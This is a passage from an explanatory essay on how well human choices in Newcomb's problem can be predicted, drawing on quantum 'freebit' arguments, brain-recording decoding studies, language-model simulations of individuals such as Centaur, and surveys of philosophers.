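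Aaronson himself asks how quickly a quantum event could affect a choice and what else it would affect. An event that takes ten seconds to do so could plausibly be part of making the choice, but the connection becomes absurd if the delay is a year. He guesses that 30 seconds is possible but says nobody has established it. The event must also affect little besides the brain. If the photon left a trace on something else that a predictor could measure, she could learn about it without measuring the brain.

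The more recent *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) questions the first step. It grants that single quantum events can have large effects, as when a cosmic ray damages DNA and causes cancer. But it finds little evidence that they can generally determine whether a neuron fires, and argues that nervous systems are often largely insensitive to exactly which neurons fire. It attributes the openness of brain activity to general noisiness instead. This weakens the case for freebits, though it doesn't rule out that a quantum event sometimes changes a choice.

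### Quantum effects without a quantum computer

Freebits don't require the brain to be a quantum computer, and Aaronson argues that it isn't one. A quantum computer needs many particles to stay entangled, and stray interactions with the surroundings destroy entanglement, a process called decoherence. When he wrote, complicated entangled states usually lasted a few seconds at most, even when cooled to near absolute zero in a laboratory, so it would be almost miraculous if they lasted long in a warm, wet brain. He cites calculations by the physicist Max Tegmark as perhaps the most detailed version of this argument. He also argues that quantum computers are good at tasks such as factoring enormous numbers, which people do badly and which would not have helped their ancestors survive.

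Decoherence is a good reason to reject theories in which distant neurons share a quantum state, but it doesn't stop a brief quantum event in one molecule from having lasting effects. *A Quantum-Classical Model of Brain Dynamics* (2023) takes up the physicist Pascual Jordan's idea that a few quantum variables could change the behaviour of a much larger classical system. *Time-Irreversible Quantum-Classical Dynamics of Molecular Models in the Brain* (2025) accepts that decoherence rules out coherence across large regions of the brain, and proposes models in which a few quantum variables, shielded from decoherence, interact with many classical ones. It also cites studies suggesting that quantum effects matter in ion channels. Both papers model what could happen, and neither reports a quantum event that changed an animal's behaviour.

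Even if somebody observed such an event, the predictor would face ordinary quantum noise, which has known odds, unless the event also involved a freebit. No experiment on neurons could settle whether it did, because that is a question for cosmology.

### The weather and the gerbil

Aaronson distinguishes the brain from the weather, which is also chaotic but which nobody thinks has any special freedom. He argues that the weather's unpredictability is merely probabilistic. Suppose a supercomputer measures every molecule in the atmosphere as precisely as quantum mechanics allows and calculates a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a particular day next year. Adding one butterfly might change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23%, because the forecast already averages over a huge number of possible histories. A neuron, by contrast, fires if its input passes a threshold,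 so a tiny push at the right moment could make it fire and change the probability of a choice. The effects may also last longer, since one bad decision can alter the rest of a life, while a butterfly almost certainly can't change how often storms occur.

The brain's ordinary noise weakens this reply. Suppose 10,000 random influences, each equally likely to push either way, settle a very close choice by majority, and a single freebit adds one more push. The freebit matters only if the others tie, which has a probability of about 0.8%. A predictor who knew nothing about the freebit could still put the chance of one-boxing between 49.6% and 50.4%. If a hundred freebits all pushed the same way, the chance could be as low as 16% or as high as 84%. So freebits can make much difference only if many of them act together or the choice depends on very few neurons.

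Aaronson considers another objection the most serious. He imagines a program that converses as well as a person and runs on an ordinary, deterministic computer. When two options seem about equally good, the program breaks the tie using the movements of a gerbil in a nearby box. If the gerbil's movements are subject to Knightian uncertainty, so are the program's answers. It seems absurd that a gerbil could give a program freedom, and just as absurd that a source of noise inside the skull could give a person freedom.

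Aaronson answers that an engineer could replace the gerbil with a different source of random numbers without changing the program. But the brain's noise may be so mixed up with its thinking that nobody could replace the noise without altering the thinking. He admits that this isn't conclusive, because the smallest features that matter for thought may be far larger than the scale at which the no-cloning theorem applies. In that case, the brain's noise could also be replaced without altering its thinking.

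More importantly for a predictor, the program consults the gerbil only to break ties. If the program clearly prefers one box, she can predict its choice without knowing anything about the gerbil. Aaronson allows that people may be similar. He mentions the philosopher Robert Kane's suggestion that people exercise real freedom in only a few decisions that shape their characters, and otherwise run on autopilot. A machine might then correctly predict what someone eats, watches and wears but regularly fail to predict the choices that change her life. Newcomb's problem could be one of those choices for somebody who had never thought about it, but probably not for a philosopher who has defended one-boxing for years.

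Aaronson lists several discoveries that would refute the freebit picture. It would fail if psychologists learned to predict people as accurately as astronomers predict comets, even if the predictions gave only probabilities. It would also fail if every quantum state that affects a brain had a measurable source, or if amplification took far too long. He says few things would make him happier than such research proving the picture wrong.

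### Kalai's argument from noisy quantum computers

In *Quantum Computers, Predictability, and Free Will* (2022), the mathematician Gil Kalai reaches a similar conclusion without freebits. He argues that nobody will ever build a useful quantum computer. Such a machine needs error correction, which works only if the noise in each operation is below a threshold, and Kalai thinks engineers can't get below it. He also argues that a small fluctuation in the noise can greatly change how likely the machine is to output any given string of zeros and ones. Since nobody can track these fluctuations, nobody can predict even the probabilities.

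*Quantum Computers, Predictability, and Free Will* argues that if nobody can predict a small noisy quantum computer, even probabilistically, then nobody can predict a brain, because the quantum processes in a brain are presumably more complex.

Engineering results could prove the first part of the argument wrong. In 2019, researchers at Google announced that their 53-qubit Sycamore machine had done a calculation that was practically impossible for an ordinary computer. Kalai disputes the result but concedes that it would be in tension with his argument if verified. Successful error correction would be even stronger evidence against his argument, because it would show that the noise can be low enough.

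The second part is doubtful even if Kalai is right about quantum computers. A brain may contain quantum processes that nobody can predict and still make choices that hardly depend on them. In his mathematical work, Kalai distinguishes "noise-stable" behaviour, which small errors barely affect, from "noise-sensitive" behaviour, which they scramble. He accepts that one system can have both, and that people can predict a reliable digital computer almost perfectly, although its parts obey quantum mechanics too.

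Two simple rules illustrate the difference. Suppose 101 cells each signal 0 or 1 at random, and each signal then has a 1% chance of flipping. If the brain goes with the majority, the errors change its choice about 5% of the time. If it one-boxes whenever the number of 1s is odd, a single flipped signal reverses the choice, and the errors change it more than 40% of the time. The agent who counts the letters in her camp memories uses a rule like the second, since one more letter would have made her take both boxes. Someone who weighs her reasons uses a rule more like the first, so a predictor could often be right about her without knowing what every cell did.

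## Predicting a choice from brain recordings

Slezak's machine for playing Newcomb's problem would read a person's brain just before she chose and fill the box accordingly. Neuroscientists have built parts of such a machine. Their systems predict choices better than chance, but mostly choices the person had no reason to care about, such as which of two buttons to press.

### The readiness potential

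The signal that Slezak wanted to use is the readiness potential, an electrical build-up in the brain that the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet made famous. Libet asked people to watch a clock, flex a wrist whenever they felt like it, and note when they first felt the urge. According to *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, they reported feeling the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain had started the act before the person was aware of wanting to move.

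Finding this build-up before movements does not show that it can predict them. To find it, researchers average 40 or more recordings, which they line up afterwards on the moment of movement, so they look only at stretches of time that ended in a movement. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* that researchers don't check whether a movement follows every build-up. Suppose every movement follows a build-up, but nine in ten build-ups subside without a movement. Someone who predicted a movement at each build-up would be wrong 90% of the time, and Libet's averages would look the same.

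*An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) explains why false alarms might be common. In the model, activity in the brain's movement areas drifts up and down at random, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. An average of recordings that all end at the threshold has to slope towards it, even if the brain wasn't preparing anything. The researchers chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving. With those settings, the model also accounted for 96% of the variation in the build-up of brain activity averaged across 14 people.

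They also had people do Libet's task while an occasional click told them to press a button at once. The clicks came at unpredictable times, so nobody could prepare for them. Yet the fastest third of responses followed a larger build-up than the slowest third, and that build-up began well before the click. According to the model, activity in the fast cases happened to be near the threshold already when the click came.

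Random drift may not be the whole explanation. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) compared people skipping a wait when they chose with people skipping it on instruction. Their EEGs varied less from trial to trial as a skip approached, and this drop was larger when people chose the timing themselves. In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues (2022) could predict lever pulls three to five seconds ahead, which also suggests some structure beyond noise.

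For a predictor, it hardly matters whether the build-up is preparation or drift, because someone close to the threshold is more likely to move soon either way. But Newcomb's predictor already knows that the agent will choose and needs to know which option. Preliminary EEG results in *Exploring the neural correlates of spontaneity* (Jeay-Bizot, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2023) suggest that the early build-up helps little in predicting which option someone will choose. The build-up began a second or more before people pressed a button. About 500 milliseconds ahead, a computer could predict whether they would press at all, but when they chose left or right at the last moment, it could not predict the side better than chance until very close to the movement.

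### Single neurons

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start, which lets researchers record individual neurons. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, recorded 1,019 neurons in 12 such patients during Libet's task. Their program used 256 neurons from the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, and predicted the decision to press with more than 80% accuracy about 700 milliseconds before the moment when patients said they had decided.

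The program had to tell whether a piece of recording came from just before a decision or from a baseline period one to two seconds earlier, so guessing would be right half the time. Fried and colleagues pooled the 256 neurons from different patients and treated them as a single population. With 37 neurons recorded together in one session, accuracy was 73% half a second before the decision.

The program could also estimate when a decision would occur. It detected 98% of the decisions and placed them 152 milliseconds too early on average, with a standard deviation of 370 milliseconds. Three other patients chose which hand to use as well as when to move. Fried and colleagues report that they could predict the hand from the neurons' activity well above chance, but they describe the sample as small.

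### Which of two buttons

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known attempt to predict which option people will choose. People lay in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, and watched a letter that changed twice a second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a left or right button, then reported which letter had been showing when they decided. A program learned which patterns of brain activity went with each button. Activity in one region at the front of the brain held information about the choice seven seconds before the time people said they had decided. Because blood oxygen changes later than the activity of the neurons, the information may have been present as much as ten seconds before.

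The accuracy was only 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Bode, He and colleagues repeated the task on 11 people with a more powerful scanner and got 57% (*Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using UItra-High Field fMRI*, 2011). *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, a later review, puts the accuracy of such predictions at 55–60%. Soon and colleagues also did their decoding after the experiment, counting back from each decision. A predictor working live wouldn't know that a decision was seven seconds away, although other brain regions gave some indication of its timing from about five seconds before.

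Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, tested whether choices in this task could be predicted without brain recordings. They gave 20 students the same task without a scanner and trained a program to predict each press from the previous press alone. The program was right 61.6% of the time for the 12 students whose presses were balanced enough to meet Soon and colleagues' standard. For all 19 students with usable data, it was right 55.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

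They suspect that the scans contain the same information. Soon and colleagues had excluded 24 of 36 people for pressing one button too often, but their rule would still admit someone who pressed left 12 times and right 20 times. Always guessing "right" for that person would be correct 62.5% of the time. Soon and colleagues then analysed equal numbers of left and right presses, which removes this advantage but leaves an imbalance in the presses that came just before them. If the scan still shows a trace of the last press, a program can use that trace to predict the next press without detecting any early sign of a decision.

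There is evidence against this explanation. Soon and colleagues say they checked for carry-over between trials, and their trials lasted more than 20 seconds on average. The accuracy of their predictions also rose before each decision and fell after it, whereas one would expect a trace of the previous press to fade. Lages and Jaworska think uneven gaps between presses might produce such a rise, but accept that their results aren't enough to dismiss the original finding.

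In a second experiment, people chose whether to add or subtract two numbers, and the previous choice predicted the next with 64.1% accuracy. An earlier scanning study of the same task had reported accuracies of 61% and 71% from two brain regions. Brain scans may therefore improve on predictions from past choices alone, but it is hard to say by how much. Aaronson's program, which used only past key presses, predicted choices more accurately than Soon and colleagues' scans did.

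### A game for money

Maoz, Ye and colleagues came closer to building Slezak's machine in *Predicting Action Content On-Line and in Real Time before Action Onset* (2012). Epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes played a game against an experimenter. After a five-second countdown, the patient and the experimenter each raised a hand. The patient won 10 cents if the hands differed and lost 10 cents if they matched. Half a second before the signal to move, a computer used the patient's brain activity to predict which hand she would raise, then played a tone in the experimenter's ear indicating which hand he should raise.

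Two patients played against the live system, which correctly predicted one patient's choices 72% of the time and the other's 63% of the time. At those rates, the patients could expect to lose 4.4 and 2.6 cents a round, respectively. Like the agent in Death in Damascus, they wanted the predictor to be wrong, and tossing a coin would have brought their expected losses to zero. The system used only brain activity, not a record of past choices, though that activity might have contained a trace of the last move.

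Maoz and colleagues then ran an improved version on stored recordings from seven patients. It was about 65% accurate more than four seconds before the signal and 83% accurate close to it. When it could skip the 30% of rounds in which it was least confident, it was right in 92% of the rest, so it would have been right in about 62% of the skipped rounds. Newcomb's predictor can't skip anyone, so 83% is the more relevant figure.

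The patients had the whole countdown to choose a hand, so the system may partly have detected choices they had already made. Suppose it was right 83% of the time when a patient had already chosen and 50% of the time when they hadn't. An accuracy of 65% four seconds ahead would then mean that patients had already chosen in about 45% of rounds.

### How the accuracies compare with the break-even points

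If a person chooses each option equally often and the errors are symmetrical, an accuracy of 60% is a discrimination of 0.2. The last column below gives the amount that the prize in the opaque box would have to exceed for one-boxing to pay, with $1,000 in the other box. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in each case.

| Study | People | Lead time | Accuracy | Discrimination | Prize needed |
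|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bode and colleagues | 11 | several seconds | 57% | 0.14 | $7,100 |
| Soon and colleagues | 12 | 7 to 10 seconds | 60% | 0.20 | $5,000 |
| Lages and Jaworska, last press only | 12 | one trial | 61.6% | 0.23 | $4,300 |
| Maoz and colleagues, live, second patient | 1 | 0.5 seconds | 63% | 0.26 | $3,800 |
| Maoz and colleagues, live, first patient | 1 | 0.5 seconds | 72% | 0.44 | $2,300 |
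| Maoz and colleagues, stored recordings | 7 | close to the signal | 83% | 0.66 | $1,500 |

Fried and colleagues' 80% doesn't belong in the table because it concerns whether a decision was near, not which option the patient would choose.

If the box held a million dollars, even the weakest of these systems would have more than a hundred times the discrimination it needed. Yet the scanners' discrimination isn't much higher than the 0.15 or so that people achieved by talking to each other before a prisoner's dilemma. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but reading a brain doesn't yet give a predictor an overwhelming advantage.

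These programs would also have less data in Newcomb's problem. They mostly learned from a person's earlier choices in the same task, sometimes within the same hour, but Newcomb's agent may choose only once. The patient whose choices the live system predicted with 63% accuracy is a partial exception, because Maoz and colleagues used settings that had worked on average for previous patients instead of training the system on that patient.

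### Choices that matter

Nobody in the button-pressing experiments had a reason to prefer left to right. In a 2019 experiment, Maoz and colleagues tested whether the readiness potential also precedes choices that people care about. They showed people pairs of charities and analysed the EEGs of 18 participants. In some rounds, the participant chose which charity would receive $1,000. In others, both charities received $500 whichever key the participant pressed.

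The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary presses but was absent, or at least much weaker, before the deliberate ones. A later signal, which reflects preparation to move a particular hand, was the same in both. People took more than twice as long over the deliberate choices, but several analyses suggested that this didn't explain the difference in readiness potential. To account for that difference, Maoz and colleagues extend Schurger's model so that random drift in the movement areas settles an arbitrary choice, while a comparison of values, probably elsewhere in the brain, settles a deliberate one.

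A Newcomb machine that relied on the readiness potential might therefore fail with a million dollars at stake. Some other signal might still work, since deliberate choices must also have causes in the brain. In the fMRI study *Voluntary action as problem-solving* (2025), 26 people planned their own solutions to a puzzle instead of following prompts, and used regions that overlap with those involved in simple voluntary movements. This is mildly encouraging, though it doesn't show that anyone could read the chosen solution from those regions. In *Predicting Decisions in Human Social Interactions Using Real-Time fMRI and Pattern Classification*, Hollmann, Rieger and colleagues (2011) took on the more realistic task of predicting a partner's decision while the two were still interacting.

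The charity experiment also had a much simpler predictor: participants' earlier ratings of the charities, which matched their deliberate choices 91% of the time. The match was 99% when they had rated the two charities very differently and 83% when the ratings were close. In the drift-diffusion model, 99% and 83% correspond to va/s² of about 2.3 and 0.8, if the ratings were correct. The ratings predicted deliberate choices better than any of these recordings predicted a choice of hand or button. For the arbitrary presses, where nothing was at stake, the ratings matched only 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

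### Does a brain signal count as a prediction?

If one of these systems were used to fill Newcomb's box, an FDT agent would need to know why the system's readings matched people's choices. The same 60% accuracy could have several explanations.

The scan might contain only a trace of the person's last press. Like the birth certificates, that trace would be there whatever she went on to conclude, so an FDT agent would take both boxes. Or the scan might show a leaning that arises before she has considered anything and then influences her choice, as the lesion does in the smoking case. Under FDT, she should take both boxes in this case too.

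This second possibility makes a better test case than the lesion, which needs an agent who is unsure of her own desires. If Soon and colleagues are right, people are unaware of the leaning for several seconds, so the tickle defence may not help an EDT agent, and she should take one box. But she would have to assume that the correlation, which was measured in people acting on an urge, applied to her. Someone who had worked out an argument for one-boxing might take one box whichever way she leaned, and then the scan would not discriminate between her taking one box and taking both.

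A recording could instead capture the reasoning as it happens. As a person weighs her reasons, the balance of evidence in her brain may already favour one box, and a machine that detected this would have information about the procedure that produces her choice. An FDT agent should count whatever ability this gives the machine to tell one choice from the other.

If the person has already decided by the time the machine makes its prediction, as some of the patients in the hand-raising game may have, even under CDT she has a reason to settle on one box. Her decision causes the brain signal, and the signal causes the machine to add the million. Once the box is full, though, a CDT agent would want to change her mind and take both. Maoz and colleagues suggest that real-time prediction would let researchers study such reversals. An important question is whether someone who intended to switch at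 the last moment would have a different brain signal from someone who sincerely meant to take one box.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by changing the prizes from round to round. If a signal reflects a person's reasoning, it should shift towards one-boxing before she moves when the opaque box might hold more. If it is instead a trace of her last choice, the new prizes shouldn't shift it, so it should predict her choice less accurately when they change her mind. The button-pressing experiments couldn't test this because neither button paid more than the other.

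## Predicting a choice from a person's words and past behaviour

Maoz and colleagues could have predicted most of the deliberate choices between charities just from people's earlier ratings of them. Other researchers have tried to predict a much wider range of choices this way. They give a language model a transcript of an interview with a person, her survey answers or a record of her past choices, and compare its predictions with what she does.

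### The noise ceiling

People don't always answer the same question in the same way. Researchers often use people's consistency to estimate the noise ceiling, which is the best accuracy any predictor could reach. Suppose someone fills in a questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, and repeats 80% of her answers. The estimated ceiling is then 80%, and a predictor who agrees with 68% of her later answers has reached 85% of it (68/80).

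The true ceiling can be higher, because the earlier answers are noisy too. If each question has two options and the person gives her usual answer with probability q each time, her two answers match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 80% when q is about 89%. A predictor who knew all her usual answers would be right 89% of the time, so 68% would be only 77% of the ceiling. But her answers would also match 80% of the time if she always gave the same answer to 60% of the questions and picked at random on the rest. In that case no predictor could do better than 80%, so consistency alone doesn't determine the ceiling.

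### Simulating a thousand people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used a computer to interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. They then gave a language model each transcript and told it to answer as that person would. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, the simulations matched 69% of people's answers. People repeated 81% of their own answers two weeks later. Relative to that consistency, the simulations' accuracy was 85%, compared with 71% for simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and politics.

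A 2026 revision of the study repeats the analysis with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds simpler predictors for comparison. The last column covers five economic games played for real money, including a prisoner's dilemma. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual choice on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers right | Error in the games |
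|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer, or the average choice in a game | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same data, with a model trained on participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.24 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The best simulation without extra training has a normalized accuracy of 92%, compared with 75% for giving everyone the most common answer. Knowing someone's demographics adds only about one percentage point of raw accuracy to that baseline, while an interview and a survey together add 13.5 points.

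If Newcomb's problem were like a typical survey question, the richer data would be more than enough. Imagine a question with two answers, where 59.3% of people choose the commoner one and the predictor gives each answer as often as people do. An accuracy of 72.8% would then be a discrimination of 0.44, and one-boxing would pay whenever M was more than about 2.3k. (The real survey questions had 3.7 options on average, so this is only an illustration.)

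But the interviews didn't help predict choices in the games, which are more like Newcomb's problem. No simulation without extra training did better than guessing the average choice. The trained model had a smaller error, but it predicted the same choice for nearly everyone. Park and colleagues say the simulations failed because they chose too much like people who care only about maximizing their earnings. Even if a predictor correctly assumed that someone cares only about money, it couldn't infer from this how many boxes she will take, since one-boxers and two-boxers both think they are maximizing their earnings.

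*Identity from the Outside* (2026) rightly warns that the 85% figure is normalized and covers only questionnaires and tasks. It also repeats the original study's claim that the simulations predicted behaviour in economic games comparably well, but the revised results don't support that claim.

### Centaur

A different approach is to train a model on millions of other people's choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments and rewrote the experiments as text. They then further trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on this text and called the result Centaur. For each experiment, they trained it on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on data from the other 10%.

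Centaur takes as input the instructions and the participant's behaviour so far, then assigns a probability to each possible next choice. Binz and colleagues scored it by the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual choice, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44 (a typical probability of about 64%), Llama without the extra training 0.58 (about 56%), and specialized psychological models 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur scored better than the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well in some experiments unlike any in its training data, including a test of logical reasoning.

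This is strong evidence that people's choices contain patterns that older models miss, but predicting the next choice from the previous ones can be easy. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, give the example of someone choosing repeatedly between two slot machines. One machine pays out more often at first, but the other becomes better halfway through. Suppose she picks the first machine 55 times and then the second 45 times. A predictor who always expects her to repeat her last choice is right 98 times out of 99 and misses only the switch, the one choice that shows she has learned something.

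They therefore let Centaur play by itself, with its own earlier choices in place of a person's. After the machines swapped, it adapted only weakly on average, and in some runs it kept choosing the first machine. This task compared Centaur with a simple learning model, not with people. A second task did have human data. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, and Centaur didn't reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had used the same task as evidence in Centaur's favour, because Centaur earned about as many points as people did (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. In a third task, a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data, a specialized model was better than Centaur both at predicting people's next choices and at behaving like them.

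Other critics found that Centaur has abilities people don't. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests in which its short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike a person's. According to O'Grady (2025), it could recall far more digits than people can.

More recent work uses Centaur as a substitute for volunteers. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) says that data from such models are often hard to distinguish from human behaviour, but recommends that researchers keep checking them against new human data. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents ran experiments on 25 simulated participants at a time and built theories from the results, which were then tested on ten experiments with real people. The paper reports that such theories can generalize to humans. That would show that Centaur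 has captured some general patterns in human choice, but the simulated participants don't represent specific people, so the result is little evidence about how well a given person's choices can be predicted.

Newcomb's predictor would usually have no record of the person's choices in the same task, which is Centaur's main advantage. Binz and colleagues also acknowledge that their data mostly leave out age, personality and other differences between individuals.

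### Choices and life outcomes

A well-known attempt to predict what happens to people over several years went much worse. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported on the Fragile Families Challenge. The organizers gave researchers data from a long-running study of several thousand American families, covering a child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's grades and whether the family had faced eviction. Of the 160 teams that took part, many used machine learning. Even the best predictions were not very accurate, and they were only slightly better than those of a simple model that used a few of the variables.

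This doesn't contradict the survey results, because the tasks are very different. A survey question describes everything the person has to respond to and lists the possible answers, and she replies within seconds. Whether a family faces eviction six years later depends on illnesses, jobs and landlords that nobody could have asked about when the child was nine. If an outcome depended on ten independent later events, a predictor who could foresee each with 90% accuracy would foresee all ten only about 35% of the time.

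The noise ceiling is also much harder to find for life outcomes. Researchers can ask someone the same question twice, but they can't have her live the same six years again. So the poor results may mean that the outcomes were mostly unpredictable or that the data lacked something important.

Newcomb's problem is closer to a survey question, since the agent chooses once, between two options that someone has just described to her. If the predictor filled the box years in advance, the problem would be more like the Fragile Families Challenge, because the agent might hear new arguments or study philosophy before she chose.

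### A Newcomb predictor made from a survey

The crudest predictor would know only what kind of person the agent is. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, has asked philosophers about Newcomb's problem more than once. A comment on a LessWrong post called *Newcomb's problem* gives results from an early survey of 931 philosophers: 21% favoured one box, 31% favoured two, and most of the rest were undecided or didn't know the problem well enough. Among the 31 who specialized in decision theory, 26% favoured one box and 61% favoured two. Leaving out everyone without a preference, those percentages give roughly these numbers:

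| | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theorists | 8 | 19 |
| Other philosophers | 188 | 270 |

Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty for decision theorists and fills it for everyone else. She expects one-boxing from 188 of the 196 one-boxers (95.9%) and 270 of the 289 two-boxers (93.4%), so her discrimination is 0.025. That is about 25 times what she needs with the standard prizes, where k/M is 0.001, and one-boxing pays as long as M is more than 40k. But only 43% of her predictions are right, compared with 60% if she predicted two-boxing for everybody.

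If her probability of filling the box instead equalled the share of one-boxers in the agent's group, as it would for Hoang's predictor, her discrimination would fall to 0.003. That would still narrowly justify one-boxing with the standard prizes.

Among those with a preference, 30% of the decision theorists and 41% of the others favoured one box, but with only 27 decision theorists, this 11-point gap could easily be due to chance. Even if the gap is real, it matters only to an agent who doesn't know which group she is in or how the predictor works. A philosopher who knows these things should take both boxes even under EDT, like the Scot whose predictor goes by nationality.

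A more sophisticated model of groups wouldn't solve this. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that estimates how groups will answer survey questions without using any individual's records. On unseen questions from surveys it had trained on, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have to move to a different option to match the real distribution. Such a model might estimate very accurately that 40% of a group would one-box and still be unable to predict which members would do so.

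It is also unclear whether people would act as they say they would in a survey. One commenter on the LessWrong post doubts that people who say they would two-box would really turn down a million dollars, while another plans to one-box but isn't sure he would manage it with $1,000 in front of him. A third offered about 20 people two real boxes, using one quarter as the small prize and four as the large one. Almost all took one box, although he hadn't claimed to be an accurate predictor and had filled the boxes before he knew who would be choosing. If he always put in the four quarters, he was right nearly every time, but his discrimination was zero because he made the same prediction for everyone.

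### Her reasoning, or people like her?

An FDT agent needs to know whether a forecast would have been different if she had reasoned differently. The revised study by Park and colleagues offers some evidence, because its richer simulations reflect individuals and not just types of people. Simulations based only on demographics matched the real person 61% of the time and a generic simulation of no particular person 75% of the time. Simulations based on an interview and a survey matched the real person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64% of the time.

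That doesn't mean they reproduce anyone's reasoning. In the interviews, people state the answer to about one in ten survey questions, and they say something that could let a reader infer the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. That forecast can be right without depending on how the student would think about the question.

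Suppose an interviewer asks the agent about Newcomb's problem, and she works through it and says she would take one box. If the predictor fills the box because of her answer, the prediction depends on an earlier run of her decision procedure, much as if the predictor had simulated her. An FDT agent should take that dependence into account when she chooses, provided she would reason the same way with the boxes in front of her. But if she knows what the interview is for, she has a reason to say "one box" whatever she intends, and the predictor has to work out whether she is lying.

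Several critics argue that Centaur doesn't represent human reasoning. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition and expects that it would fit almost any data with statistical regularities. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur predicts how a story about somebody in an experiment will continue, but never takes part in an experiment itself. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) concludes that it is fundamentally limited in understanding instructions. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can produce the same outputs by different processes, so a match in behaviour can't show that Centaur thinks as people do.

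These are good objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they matter less here. Subjunctive dependence requires only that the predictor's model represent the agent's procedure well enough to give the same answers. A storyteller who always knew how a particular person's story would end would be a good predictor. The important question is whether the model's answers still match the person's when something happens that would change the person's mind.

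As with the brain signals, experimenters could test this by changing the prizes or showing the person a new argument. Swapping the slot machines was such a test, and Centaur did poorly when it had to respond to the change without seeing a person's response. This suggests that its predictions rely heavily on people's habits. A person's habit of taking one box would help predict her choice, but under FDT it gives her a reason to one-box only if the habit comes from the same reasoning she is about to use.

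### When people know that someone is predicting them

In most of these experiments, participants had nothing to gain or lose from the forecast. Newcomb's agent knows about the predictor and has a million dollars at stake, which might change how she chooses.

Psychologists have put versions of Newcomb's problem to people for decades. In 1992, Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a program had predicted their choices, and 65% took one box. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) objects that this wasn't a real Newcomb problem. The program didn't exist, only about a dollar was at stake, and people may not have believed that the stated accuracy applied to them.

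Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran a larger version for small amounts of money. One box held $1. The other held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A comparison group heard that a random device had decided what the second box held. In the first study, 41% one-boxed with the AI and 26% with the random device. In the second, 42% to 45% one-boxed with the AI and 15% with the random device.

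Naito and Shirado conclude that the AI made people reason more like EDT agents. But with these prizes k/M is one third, so a predictor who errs equally often both ways must be right more than 67% of the time for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff. Participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, the expected payoff is $1.86 for one box and $2.14 for two, so EDT recommends taking both. Some participants may have thought the AI was much more accurate than that, but one-boxers' and two-boxers' estimates didn't differ significantly. Many one-boxers were therefore probably not following EDT's arithmetic, even if they felt that the AI somehow knew what they would do.

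The study doesn't measure how predictable people are, because the AI made no real predictions. It shows that telling people about a predictor can change the behaviour she has to predict. A predictor who relied on the group with the random device, where 15% of people one-boxed, would greatly underestimate one-boxing among people who had heard about her. She could correct this by studying people who knew they were facing a predictor, but she would still need a way to tell one-boxers from two-boxers. Only knowledge of AI and willingness to take risks were associated with people's choices, so demographics and beliefs about free will wouldn't have helped her.

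In a final study, people played five rounds and saw the results. The AI always predicted one-boxing for some of them and two-boxing for the others. Its overall accuracy rose from 51% to 59%, although its predictions never changed. Most of the improvement came from people who kept finding the box empty and learned to take the sure dollar as well. A predictor's track record can therefore improve because people adapt to the predictions, even if the predictor learns nothing about the people. Someone who faces Newcomb's problem only once can't adapt in this way.

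Neither Park and colleagues nor Binz and colleagues tested their models on people who knew that a forecast would affect their winnings. The epilepsy patients who played against a live predictor did know this, and the predictor still beat them, but it used recordings from inside their brains.

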